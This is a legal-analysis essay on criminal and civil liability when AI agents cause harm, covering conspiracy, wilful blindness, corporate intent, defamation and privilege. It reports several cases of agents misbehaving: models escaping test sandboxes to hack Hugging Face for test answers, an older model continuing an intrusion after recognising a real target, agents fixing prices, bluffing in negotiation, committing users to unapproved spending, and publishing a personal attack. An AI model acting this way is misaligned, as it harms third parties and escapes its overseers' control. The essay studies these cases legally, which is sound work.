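Conspiracy requires at least two people to agree to commit a crime, and both must intend to carry it out. American federal courts have long held that a person can't conspire with only an undercover officer, because the officer is pretending to agree. Presumably a person can't conspire with only an AI agent either. Someone who plots a fraud with his chatbot may be guilty of fraud or attempted fraud, but he isn't guilty of conspiracy unless another human joins the plot.

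### Choosing not to know

Courts treat people who suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it as if they knew it. This is called wilful blindness. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which it borrowed the criminal rule. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court found that both conditions were met by a company that had bought a rival's deep fryer, copied it, and hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

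Suppose the furniture seller notices that four rivals' prices have moved with hers for three weeks. She thinks their agents are very probably making deals with hers, so she switches off her agent's message log. A jury could well find her wilfully blind. If she never opens the log because she is busy sanding tables, she is at worst careless, and the Court was clear that recklessness and negligence are not enough.

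Many users will fall somewhere between these two. They vaguely suspect that an agent with a difficult target might cut corners, and they would rather not hear the details. Such a general suspicion probably falls short of the test, so the test seems to leave out the people whom the law has most reason to encourage to ask questions.

### A company without a guilty employee

A company has no mind, so courts attribute its employees' intent to it. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), American companies have been criminally liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. Instructions to obey the law don't necessarily protect the company. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a fund for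 attracting conventions. The threat was part of an illegal boycott, and the appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction even though the agent had defied his instructions.

The rule still requires an employee with a guilty mind. In a hypothetical from Mondaq, a struggling hospital uses an AI agent to bill the government, with orders to maximise receipts and obey the law. After several months, the agent starts choosing billing codes that inflate the government's payments. Health care fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", and nobody at the hospital has done so. At worst, the staff were negligent in not catching the errors.

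In Mondaq's other example, a trading agent manipulates a market because it learned from a copy of the federal code that predates the ban on its tactic. The firm is protected because no human there knew about the trades. The agent's mistake about the law doesn't protect the firm, since a human trader with an old copy of the code would usually have no excuse.

Prosecutors can sometimes prove what a company knew by combining what its employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let jurors add up what different employees knew about a customer's large cash withdrawals. That could matter if one manager knew that an agent was messaging competitors and another knew that it had stopped cutting prices. But this approach doesn't help prosecutors if no employee knew anything about the agent's conduct.

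English law has traditionally been narrower, since it looked for the guilty mind among the few people who direct the company. Since 2023, senior managers have also counted for economic crimes. An English company would often not be criminally liable when a junior employee committed a crime, and Krook compares an AI agent to such an employee.

### When the agent hires people

Krook writes about agents that commit crimes in the physical world by paying people to run errands. A platform called RentAHuman already lets agents hire people for errands. One agent advertised for somebody to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. In the introduction, Krook sets out three scenarios and asks who would be criminally liable in each, mostly under English law.

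In the first case, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it builds a pyramid scheme, hiring freelancers to set up the company and organise the meetings. Something similar may already have happened on a small scale. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else.

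In the second scenario, the user hides behind a shell company or an untraceable connection, so nobody can tell what the agent's instructions were. In the third, a user directs a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents recruit other agents and people, each of whom may know only part of the plan.

| | User | Developer | People the agents hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds lawful instructions | Not liable, having intended no crime | Not liable, having foreseen none | Liable if they knew |
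| Anonymous user | Beyond reach | Unlikely to be liable | Liable if they knew |
| Team of agents hiring people | Liable if the user intended a crime | Very unlikely to be liable | Liable if they knew |

Only the first row shows a real gap in the law of intent. An anonymous user who orders a robbery is as guilty as one who signs his name, but he is harder to find. A user who passes the order through any number of agents is also guilty if he wanted the crime, though prosecutors may struggle to prove it.

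The body of Krook's paper adds scenarios with groups of users and with a user who deliberately bypasses an agent's safeguards. Krook assesses the liability of the user, agent, developer and hired worker in each of the five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in one, possibly liable in ten and not liable in nine. These figures overstate the problem, because five of the nine are for the AI agent itself, which current law can't punish, and because justice usually requires only one guilty party per scenario.

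Krook also suggests that a user who wanted one crime can be liable for a larger one of the same kind if he foresaw it as possible. That was English law until 2016, when the UK Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* that foresight is only evidence of intent. A user who asked for a small fraud and got a large one is therefore somewhat less likely to be liable for the large one than Krook suggests.

The hired workers need more attention than they usually get. If the user has vanished and the developer is too remote from the crime, the worker who rented the van is the only person left to charge. Krook notes that the police would then have a strong incentive to find a way to hold him responsible. He is protected if he honestly knew nothing, but he could count as wilfully blind if he deliberately never asked.

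### The July 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. According to OpenAI (2026), it was testing the hacking ability of several of its models and had loosened their usual refusals to hack. The test environment had one narrow outside connection, for installing software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that connection, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the test answers.

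Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its Claude models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, and they broke into three organisations' systems. For most of that time the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, and the newest stopped.

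Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a human who knowingly did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a crime. The models can't be criminals, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling in the Perplexity case in early August confirmed that an AI agent is not a "whoever" under the federal hacking law, so only the companies and their staff could be liable. But the law requires intentional access, and no human decided to break in. Partly for this reason, Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general consensus that the companies are unlikely to have violated the law.

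Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* finds almost every element of the offence in OpenAI's own announcement, but has trouble establishing whose intent it was. OpenAI never told the models to attack Hugging Face and had tried to contain them. The article compares the test to a crash test, in which taking off the brakes isn't a crime. OpenAI's staff did want their models to hack something, just as an archery coach wants his pupils to shoot. If a pupil hits a passer-by behind the target, the coach may have been careless, but he didn't intend to hurt anyone.

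In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think prosecutors could have more success arguing recklessness. One part of the hacking law covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. They argue that running a very capable hacking model with its safeguards deliberately turned off and an outside connection could amount to disregarding a known risk. They cite Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers in 1988. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though the program did its damage without further direction from him.

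The theory has a serious weakness, because in that part of the law recklessness applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged how much trouble it would cause, whereas OpenAI wanted its models to stay inside the test environment. A prosecutor would need to persuade a court that putting a model in an insecure test environment is the same as intending it to leave, and a court seems unlikely to accept that.

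### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose models were responsible. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. President Trump had ordered the attorney general in June to prioritise hacking cases involving AI. But as of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have filed criminal charges over the intrusions.

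Officials have used civil law instead. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware served a subpoena too (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). An AI safety group has sued, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", a claim OpenAI says is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

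California went furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and for misleading the public about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The state wants a court order and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer faces.

Neither of California's claims requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in, but the facts it alleges would also matter in a criminal case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of earlier escapes. The difference between ignoring and missing them matters in criminal law, because someone who saw the signs and ignored them may have been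 reckless, while someone who missed them was negligent at most. The two sides also disagree about who noticed the attack. OpenAI said in July that its own security team discovered the unusual activity, while the complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint. For crimes that require only recklessness, a record like that makes the next incident harder to excuse. Just Security describes *People v. Knoller* (2007), in which a Californian's two large dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents of aggression or lost control. She had ignored repeated advice to muzzle and train them, and a jury convicted her of second-degree murder. (California's supreme court later clarified what awareness of danger that crime requires.)

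Juries and prosecutors have been more forgiving towards companies. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto, and the jury acquitted. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company. They charged the backup driver, who had been watching a show on her phone. She was certainly at fault, but she was also the only person in the car, and Krook's van driver could find himself in the same position.

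### The seller and the $900 table

American law lets sellers watch and match one another's prices, so long as they haven't agreed to do so. If the five agents had merely stopped cutting prices because the cuts were never profitable, nobody would have committed a crime. But the agents exchanged messages and agreed on a minimum price, which would be a crime if human sales managers did it.

People who know what their software is doing cannot use it as a defence. In 2015 David Topkins pleaded guilty to fixing the prices of posters on Amazon's marketplace. He had agreed with other sellers to coordinate their prices, and he wrote code to carry out the agreement. The furniture seller, by contrast, made no such agreement for her agent to carry out.

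A prosecutor might point to the 1999 Act on electronic contracts, under which two electronic agents can form a contract that no human has reviewed. But that rule decides who must pay for the goods. It attributes the agreement to her without giving her the knowledge that a criminal conviction requires. (No court would enforce a price-fixing agreement anyway.)

Her position therefore depends on what she did before and after the agents made their deal. Since a conspiracy needs two guilty humans, the table covers cases where at least one rival knew about the scheme.

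| What the seller did | Her likely criminal position |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to agree prices with rivals | Guilty |
| Read about the $900 minimum and let it stand | Probably guilty, having joined knowingly |
| Thought a deal very likely and switched off the log | Probably guilty, through wilful blindness |
| Asked for profit and never looked | Not guilty |

Even a seller who wanted the cartel might escape the main criminal charge if none of her rivals knew about it, because she would have agreed only with software. The FTC could still treat her invitation as unfair competition, a civil matter. Her customers could also sue for damages, but they too would have to show an agreement that a court could attribute to the sellers.

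Her provider is even safer. It sold the same agent to all five sellers and wanted none of them to break the law. Its position would be closer to Backpage's than to FedEx's if it read the messages, saw that its agents earned more by coordinating, and tuned them to coordinate more often.

### Vague goals and unread logs

If the seller's nephew had fixed prices while working as her sales manager, he would be guilty. Her company would probably be guilty too, even if she had forbidden it, as Hilton had forbidden the boycott. If she replaces him with an AI agent that does the same thing, there may be no crime, even though customers still overpay. The worst incentive in the present law is that it rewards companies for giving software the jobs in which employees are most tempted to break the law.

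Making guilt depend on what the principal knows also rewards vague instructions. "Raise profit" is safer for a seller than "raise profit, and tell me how you did it", because the agent's answer may reveal that it broke the law. A careful provider might train its agents to warn their principals about anything that looks illegal, but a warning gives the principal knowledge that could send her to prison. Some customers would prefer an agent that said nothing, so a provider whose agents gave honest warnings would lose business.

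Ignorance doesn't remove all legal risk. Regulators and victims can bring civil claims, as California has done, and a principal who keeps avoiding the truth may eventually leave evidence of wilful blindness. These risks probably matter much more to a large company with a reputation and a legal department than to a firm that doesn't expect to be investigated.

If the law instead treated an agent's apparent intent as its principal's, the seller would have good reason to read the messages, forbid contact with rivals' agents, and choose a provider that tests for collusion. But the rule could imprison someone who had taken every reasonable precaution, just as the prosecutors in Morissette would have punished an honest mistake. It would be easier to defend when applied to companies, which pay fines and can't go to prison. Small firms might still give up useful agents because they couldn't afford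 to supervise them, while large competitors kept using theirs.

Automatic attribution would also discourage companies from keeping records. Prosecutors would look for the agent's intent in its messages and written reasoning, so a company could protect itself by storing neither. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, but there is generally no duty to create them. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to weaken a safeguard, including the risks they considered and who approved it. This is good advice for a company that decided carefully, but if the decision was bad, the document is evidence that somebody saw the risk, which a prosecutor needs to prove recklessness.

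Anthropic found the intrusions only by reviewing its own records, and two of the three organisations had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them. If every intrusion it found had automatically counted as a crime by Anthropic, its lawyers might well have advised against the review that uncovered them.

Antitrust law has a partial answer to this problem. The Justice Department promises not to prosecute the first company to confess to a cartel if it reports promptly and meets other conditions. A similar promise for crimes by AI agents would suit a principal who kept full logs, found the problem and stopped it. The furniture seller would then have a reason to read the log on Monday morning, before one of her four rivals could read his and report first.

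## Replacing state of mind with standards of care

A prosecutor can't convict the furniture seller of joining a cartel that only her agent knew about, but a judge in a civil case can often ask whether she was careful. Some scholars want judges to ask about care far more often when an AI agent does harm, even where a human who did the same thing would be liable only if she had acted with knowledge or intent.

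### The argument from human liberty

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) think the best justification for requiring proof of what someone actually knew or wanted is human liberty. Lawmakers could instead judge everyone by an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would do. But people who fear punishment for honest mistakes avoid much innocent and even valuable conduct.

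Their main examples come from free speech law. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), American public officials who sue for defamation have had to prove actual malice, and courts later applied the same rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, not that the publisher acted out of spite. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages. Colorado's courts had upheld it by asking how a reasonable person would have understood the messages. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the sender was at least reckless about whether his words would be taken as threats, because people who are unsure what counts as a threat may otherwise censor themselves.

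An AI program has no political liberty, and fear of a lawsuit doesn't make it censor itself. Ayres and Balkin conclude that the reason for making liability depend on a speaker's state of mind doesn't apply when the speaker is a program, but the victim is still harmed. They would therefore hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to objective standards.

They offer courts two approaches. The first is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Judges already treat a person who knows that an injury is substantially certain as if they had intended it. The second is to require reasonable care. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, the people behind an AI program would be liable if they had designed, maintained or used it unreasonably. Where the law already holds humans to a higher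 standard than reasonable care, as it does trustees, the people behind the AI would be held to that same standard.

Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should owe a lower duty because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. If the seller would have to pay for a false accusation her nephew carelessly made against a rival, she should also have to pay when her AI agent makes the same accusation. This rule would remove much of the legal advantage of replacing the nephew with software. But Ayres and Balkin don't analyze any crimes. Carelessness is a poor basis for prison because the prisoner would be a human, whose liberty Ayres and Balkin want to protect.

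The rest of the argument has a similar gap. A lawsuit can frighten the people who would have to pay, even though it can't frighten an AI program.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT instead made up a lawsuit in which the group's founder accused its treasurer, Mark Walters, of embezzling its money, and generated the full text of the complaint. Walters, a radio host who had never been the treasurer, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

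The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists the court's three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he couldn't show any damage. Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* notes that Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters conceded that the accusation had caused him no loss.

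The ruling on fault matters most for later cases. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make things up. The court answered that this standard would impose strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every error no matter how hard it had tried to prevent it. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

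The court also treated Walters as a public figure, so he needed to prove actual malice. His *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) argued that OpenAI's warnings proved it knew it was spreading falsehoods. It quoted Sam Altman as saying he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth", and compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may not be true. Walters hadn't tried to rebut expert evidence that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce such errors, and the court relied on that evidence instead.

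The court was right that the warnings didn't prove malice. Knowing that some answers will be false is different from knowing that a particular answer is false, and if a warning proved malice, developers would stop giving them. But a warning shouldn't be a complete defence. Goldman observes that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind will fail. Ayres and Balkin borrow a better rule from product liability, under which a warning doesn't excuse a careless design.

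Goldman thinks the case was too weak to be much of a guide to stronger ones. Only one reader, who was sceptical, saw the accusation against Walters, whereas the seller's agent could have posted an accusation to thousands of people who had no reason to doubt it.

### What reasonable care would require

Ayres and Balkin think courts should treat a language model as a product that may have a defective design, rather than compare it to a careless reporter, because a model doesn't investigate as reporters do. The companies that train, adapt and offer the model would each owe a duty suited to their role. These duties would include choosing training material carefully, filtering harmful output, testing before release, fixing new problems, and planning for users who set out to defame people. The seller's provider, for example, might make its agent find a source before accusing a named person of a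 crime, and hold the post for her approval if it finds none.

To decide how much care is enough, *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) uses a formula from a 1947 judgment by Judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a provider's agents publish a million posts a year, and one in 20,000 contains a false accusation that does $40,000 of harm. That makes 50 accusations and an expected loss of $2 million a year. If a filter costing $300,000 a year would prevent half of that loss, the provider would be negligent not to buy it, because the filter costs less than the $1 million of harm it would prevent.

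Ayres and Balkin would keep the ordinary rules of defamation for people who publish what a model wrote, with two qualifications. Asking a model for damaging material about a public figure, true or not, would count as actual malice. Users would also have to take reasonable steps to check what they publish. In 2024 they thought nobody could reasonably rely on a model's output alone, but they expected that some later models might make few enough errors for users to do so. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this duty is probably shrinking for routine facts. An accusation of crime still deserves a check, because checking takes minutes and a mistake could ruin somebody.

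When an agent writes and publishes without a human deciding whether to publish, Ayres and Balkin would rely on product liability. The seller could separately be liable for carelessly letting the agent post unsupervised.

### Wilful copyright infringement

Ayres and Balkin's other example is copyright. Infringement doesn't require intent, but a court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful, and a defendant who deliberately encourages others to infringe is also liable. Since a language model can't do anything wilfully, they would ask whether the people behind it acted reasonably.

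They would also make fair use depend on whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions, such as blocking output that copies large chunks of training text, screening prompts that contain unlicensed works, and responding to owners' requests to remove material. Courts would no longer need to examine outputs one at a time. The rule would give developers a good reason to build filters but do little about the market dilution that worried Judge Chhabria.

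### Other ways to find fault

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, doubt that intent needs replacing, because judges have always inferred or imputed it to suit the purpose at hand. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he was joking. The court held him to it because the buyer had good reason to take him seriously. Gervais and Nay also cite companies' criminal liability.

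Gervais and Nay would treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional when that serves the purpose of the particular rule. They look at how much initiative the agent took, whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles, whether its design led people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain what it did, and how risky the setting was. The same conduct might count as intentional in a tort case but not in a criminal one. They cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of scholars who deny that AI can have intentions, but the two views differ only modestly in practice, since both leave responsibility with humans.

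Mukherjee and Chang would infer people's fault from the system they built. The system's goals, which a court might find in its training rewards or fine-tuning data, stand in for intent. Its predictions, such as a logged risk score, stand in for foresight, and its safeguards show how much care the developer took. A court could then put most of the blame on a user who gets past a solid safeguard with a trick prompt, or on the developer if an innocent request sets off a failure the developer knew about.

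Mukherjee and Chang would also treat a model's training data as evidence of what its developer could foresee, which goes too far. A model trained on much of the internet has processed a description of almost every risk, so hardly anything would count as unforeseeable.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, asks how the user and the agent were working together when things went wrong:

- If the user controlled each step, the agent was a tool, and ordinary product law applies.
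- If the user set a goal and the agent chose the means, the agent resembles an independent contractor, whose client usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods.
- If the user followed the agent's advice, the user resembles a professional relying on a consultant. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, were in this position.
- If the agent drifted towards a goal nobody had given it, it resembles an employee who has abandoned his work for business of his own. Yao would then make the developer strictly liable.

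Yao takes one example from the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao treats the sponsorship as a means the agent chose, so the main question is whether anything made it ask him first.

The comparison with contractors is too generous to users. A seller who told her agent only to "raise profit" would often be safer than one who gave careful instructions, as is already the case in criminal law. The comparison also explains only why the user escapes liability. A human contractor can still be sued, but when the agent is software, Yao has to rely on product liability to explain why the developer should pay instead.

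### One attack, four tests

Yao also describes an incident that suits all four approaches. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it few instructions, left it to find bugs, propose fixes, reply to comments and write a blog, and not reviewed the post.

Suppose the post had falsely accused the maintainer of taking bribes, and the maintainer was prominent enough to be a public figure. Under the actual malice rule, the maintainer would probably lose, since no human knew the accusation was false or had even read it. Presuming that the agent intended the consequences wouldn't help the maintainer much, because intending to hurt someone's reputation is different from knowing that the accusation is false. Ayres and Balkin's standard of reasonable care would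 help much more.

| | What the court asks | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | Did each take reasonable care? | Liable if it was careless to let the agent post unread | Liable if a reasonable safeguard would have stopped the post |
| Gervais and Nay | Was the conduct purposeful enough to count as intentional here? | Probably answers for the post, having delegated so broadly | Depends on the design and on what testing had shown |
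| Mukherjee and Chang | What do the system's goals, predictions and safeguards reveal? | More to blame if the instructions invited a fight | More to blame if it ignored a risk the system had flagged |
| Yao | Where did the agent leave the authorised task? | Depends on the freedom knowingly granted and any warnings ignored | May be mainly liable for allowing publication without review |

The missing approval step is the central issue under all four tests. The tests differ mainly in who pays by default. Gervais and Nay lean towards the principal, and Yao leans towards the developer or deployer. This difference may matter less here because the agent reportedly ran on a setup like OpenClaw, which users host themselves, so the operator was probably also the deployer.

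Ayres and Balkin's test is the easiest to apply because a judge doesn't have to decide whether the agent had a purpose or when it drifted. The other three tests are more useful as guides to the evidence.

### Do AI agents lack intentions?

Ayres and Balkin assumed that the AI agents of 2024 didn't have intentions the way humans do. Gervais and Nay report two relevant experiments. In one, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system while the test environment introduced faults, such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, it sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They always reached a deal, and they bluffed, for example by citing budget limits that weren't in their instructions.

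The first result shows less than it seems to, because an agent that keeps trying to build the server it was told to build is following instructions. The bluffing is more interesting, since nobody had asked for it. It also matters in practice, because a seller who lets an agent negotiate for her now has reason to expect that it may say false things. (An AI coding agent, Claude Code, set up, ran and first evaluated both experiments with little human steering, so the details deserve some caution.)

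Whether any of this is intent depends on the definition. Under the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, point out that this definition doesn't require a plan. They argue that even software that learns by trial and error and then looks up an action for each situation can act with intent.

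Their argument concerns simpler systems than language models, and treating a reward signal as a want is a large step. Language-model agents seem to fit the definition better, since they often write down an aim and a reason for the next action, though this doesn't prove what caused the action. The models that broke into Hugging Face to get test answers come fairly close to meeting the definition.

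The premise that AI agents lack intentions is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, but most of the conclusion still holds. Ayres and Balkin's argument is based on liberty, and an agent that has intentions in Duff's sense still doesn't hold back for fear of being sued.

Ashton and Franklin raise the more serious difficulty that some conduct is wrong only because of its purpose. People usually call a false statement deceptive only if the speaker knew it was false and meant someone to believe it. Competition law often prohibits conduct intended to drive rivals out of business. If courts refuse to look for intent in software, they can't apply such rules to it.

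A standard of reasonable care can partly replace state of mind, because the law already recognises negligent misrepresentation. It works badly for a price cut, which normally helps customers and may be unlawful only because of its aim. In such cases, courts will need something like Mukherjee and Chang's evidence about the goals people gave the system.

### People who use AI to speak

Suppose a retired teacher who blogs about her town council uses an AI model to search the minutes. She reports in good faith that the mayor voted to give his brother's firm a contract, but the model has misattributed an earlier mayor's vote to him. If she had misread the minutes herself, the mayor would have to prove actual malice and would almost certainly lose. Ayres and Balkin would keep the ordinary rules for people like her, but they write that users shouldn't publish what they "reasonably should know" is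 false. For statements about a mayor, that is the negligence standard *Sullivan* rejected. It would expose the teacher to more legal risk for fairly good research with AI than for poor research by hand.

Developers might hold back too, because the easiest way to avoid defaming politicians is to train a model to refuse questions about their misconduct. Voters would then lose the true answers along with the false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' interests don't change the standard, since courts don't excuse a malicious lie because people wanted to hear it. That is true of malicious lies, but the actual malice rule exists partly to let the public hear criticism that may contain honest errors, and a reasonable care standard would put that at risk.

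The First Amendment also limits what legislators can do. It is the source of the actual malice rule, so states can't replace that rule with reasonable care wherever AI output counts as protected speech. Whether AI output does count remains unsettled. The Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose defamation liability without fault, even when the plaintiff is a private person.

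A sensible compromise would keep the actual malice standard for people who read an AI draft, believe it and publish it. People who let agents publish text they haven't read would owe reasonable care, because nobody formed an honest belief that needs protecting. Developers would also owe reasonable care, but courts should include in a safeguard's burden, the B in Hand's formula, the true answers it would block.

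### California's ban on blaming the AI

When a plaintiff claims that AI caused harm, California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, which describes it as a rule for businesses. The law's text covers any defendant, so it would also apply to the furniture seller personally. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature gave defamatory content as one case where defendants might otherwise try this argument.

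The statute bars only the defence that the AI acted by itself. It doesn't make anyone liable, set a standard of care, or attribute an agent's acts to its user. Defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and they can still argue that someone else was more at fault. The developer of the coding agent couldn't tell a jury that the agent acted by itself, but it could use much of the same evidence to argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the attack.

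The rule would have allowed every argument that won *Walters* for OpenAI. The act also covers only civil cases, so it wouldn't help a prosecutor. Its main value is probably in stopping a jury from treating an agent's independence as a reason to blame nobody.

### Who gains from knowing more

Suppose two developers sell agents that write about businesses. The first runs 10,000 test prompts about named people, finds 40 false accusations, fixes the causes of 30, and records the other 10 as unsolved. The second runs no tests. Later, each developer's agent falsely accuses somebody of fraud.

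A rule based on actual knowledge favours the second developer, which has no records of what it knew. Walters, for example, tried to use OpenAI's openness about errors against it. A reasonable care standard favours the first developer, because a developer that never tested will struggle to show that it was careful. But the first developer's record of ten unsolved problems would still be very useful to a lawyer suing it.

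Mukherjee and Chang's approach makes this problem worse, because they would use a system's own risk logs to prove what its developer could foresee. They would also hold developers responsible for what reasonable testing would have revealed, so keeping no logs wouldn't fully protect them from liability. They expect developers to invest in safeguards that help them in court and lower their insurance premiums. This seems right for a large company that can act on every warning. A small one might decide it is legally safer without a risk detector whose warnings it can't afford to follow up.

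Two proposals, one by Gervais and Nay and the other by Yao, give companies the clearest incentives to keep records. Gervais and Nay would let courts draw conclusions against a company that controls a system but can't explain what it did, and might treat a deliberate failure to test in a risky field as wilful blindness. Yao would require tamper-evident logs of prompts, approvals and actions, and could shift the burden of proof to a company whose logs are missing.

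Both approaches would also reward interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because a developer that can show why its agent made an accusation has a stronger defense. But nobody can yet fully explain a large model. If courts demanded a full explanation, every developer would fail and none would gain by improving, so courts should ask whether the developer used the available methods.

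A standard of care also depends on who sets it. Goldman notes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets its own industry standard, which smaller developers may be unable to afford. Courts don't have to accept an industry's usual practice, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, although most tugs didn't carry them.

Strict liability would largely avoid the problem of incriminating test results, because the developer would be liable regardless of what it knew. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes strict or no-fault schemes for particular sectors, since it is often impossible to separate the human's contribution from the AI's. Such schemes could work well for financial losses or physical injuries, but *Gertz* rules them out for defamation.

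Where fault still matters, the law could protect honest testing. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to repairs made after an accident, partly so that owners aren't afraid to make them. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using a developer's test results as proof of fault if the developer had acted on them promptly. Ayres and Balkin mention a 2023 Senate bill that would drop the need to prove a guilty state of mind for securities law violations involving AI, but spare defendants who took reasonable steps to prevent them. Under either rule, the first developer would be glad it had run its tests, though a court would still have to decide what counts as a reasonable response to ten problems that nobody yet knows how to fix.

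## Keeping conversations with an AI agent out of court

A user's questions to a chatbot can help the people who sue or prosecute her. Suppose the furniture seller reads her agent's log and discovers the $900 price deal with her rivals' agents. She opens a public chatbot, explains what happened, and asks how much trouble she is in. Prosecutors may well be able to read what she told the chatbot. If she had asked a lawyer instead, they could hardly ever have made either of them reveal the conversation. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that the *Washington Post* has found chat histories used in 12 legal cases.

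### Privilege and work product

An evidentiary privilege lets someone withhold a confidential communication even though it is relevant. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) sets out the conditions for the American lawyer-client privilege. The communication must be between a client and a lawyer, or people acting for them. The client must treat it as confidential, and its purpose must be to get legal services from the lawyer. Clients who trust the privilege are more likely to admit embarrassing facts, and a lawyer who knows the facts can often keep clients from breaking the law. But the privilege also keeps evidence from judges and juries, so courts read it narrowly.

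The privilege protects the conversation but not the facts discussed in it. The seller can't hide her agent's messages to its rivals by forwarding them to a lawyer, because the agent didn't send them to get legal advice. She loses the privilege if she asks the lawyer to help her commit or conceal a crime.

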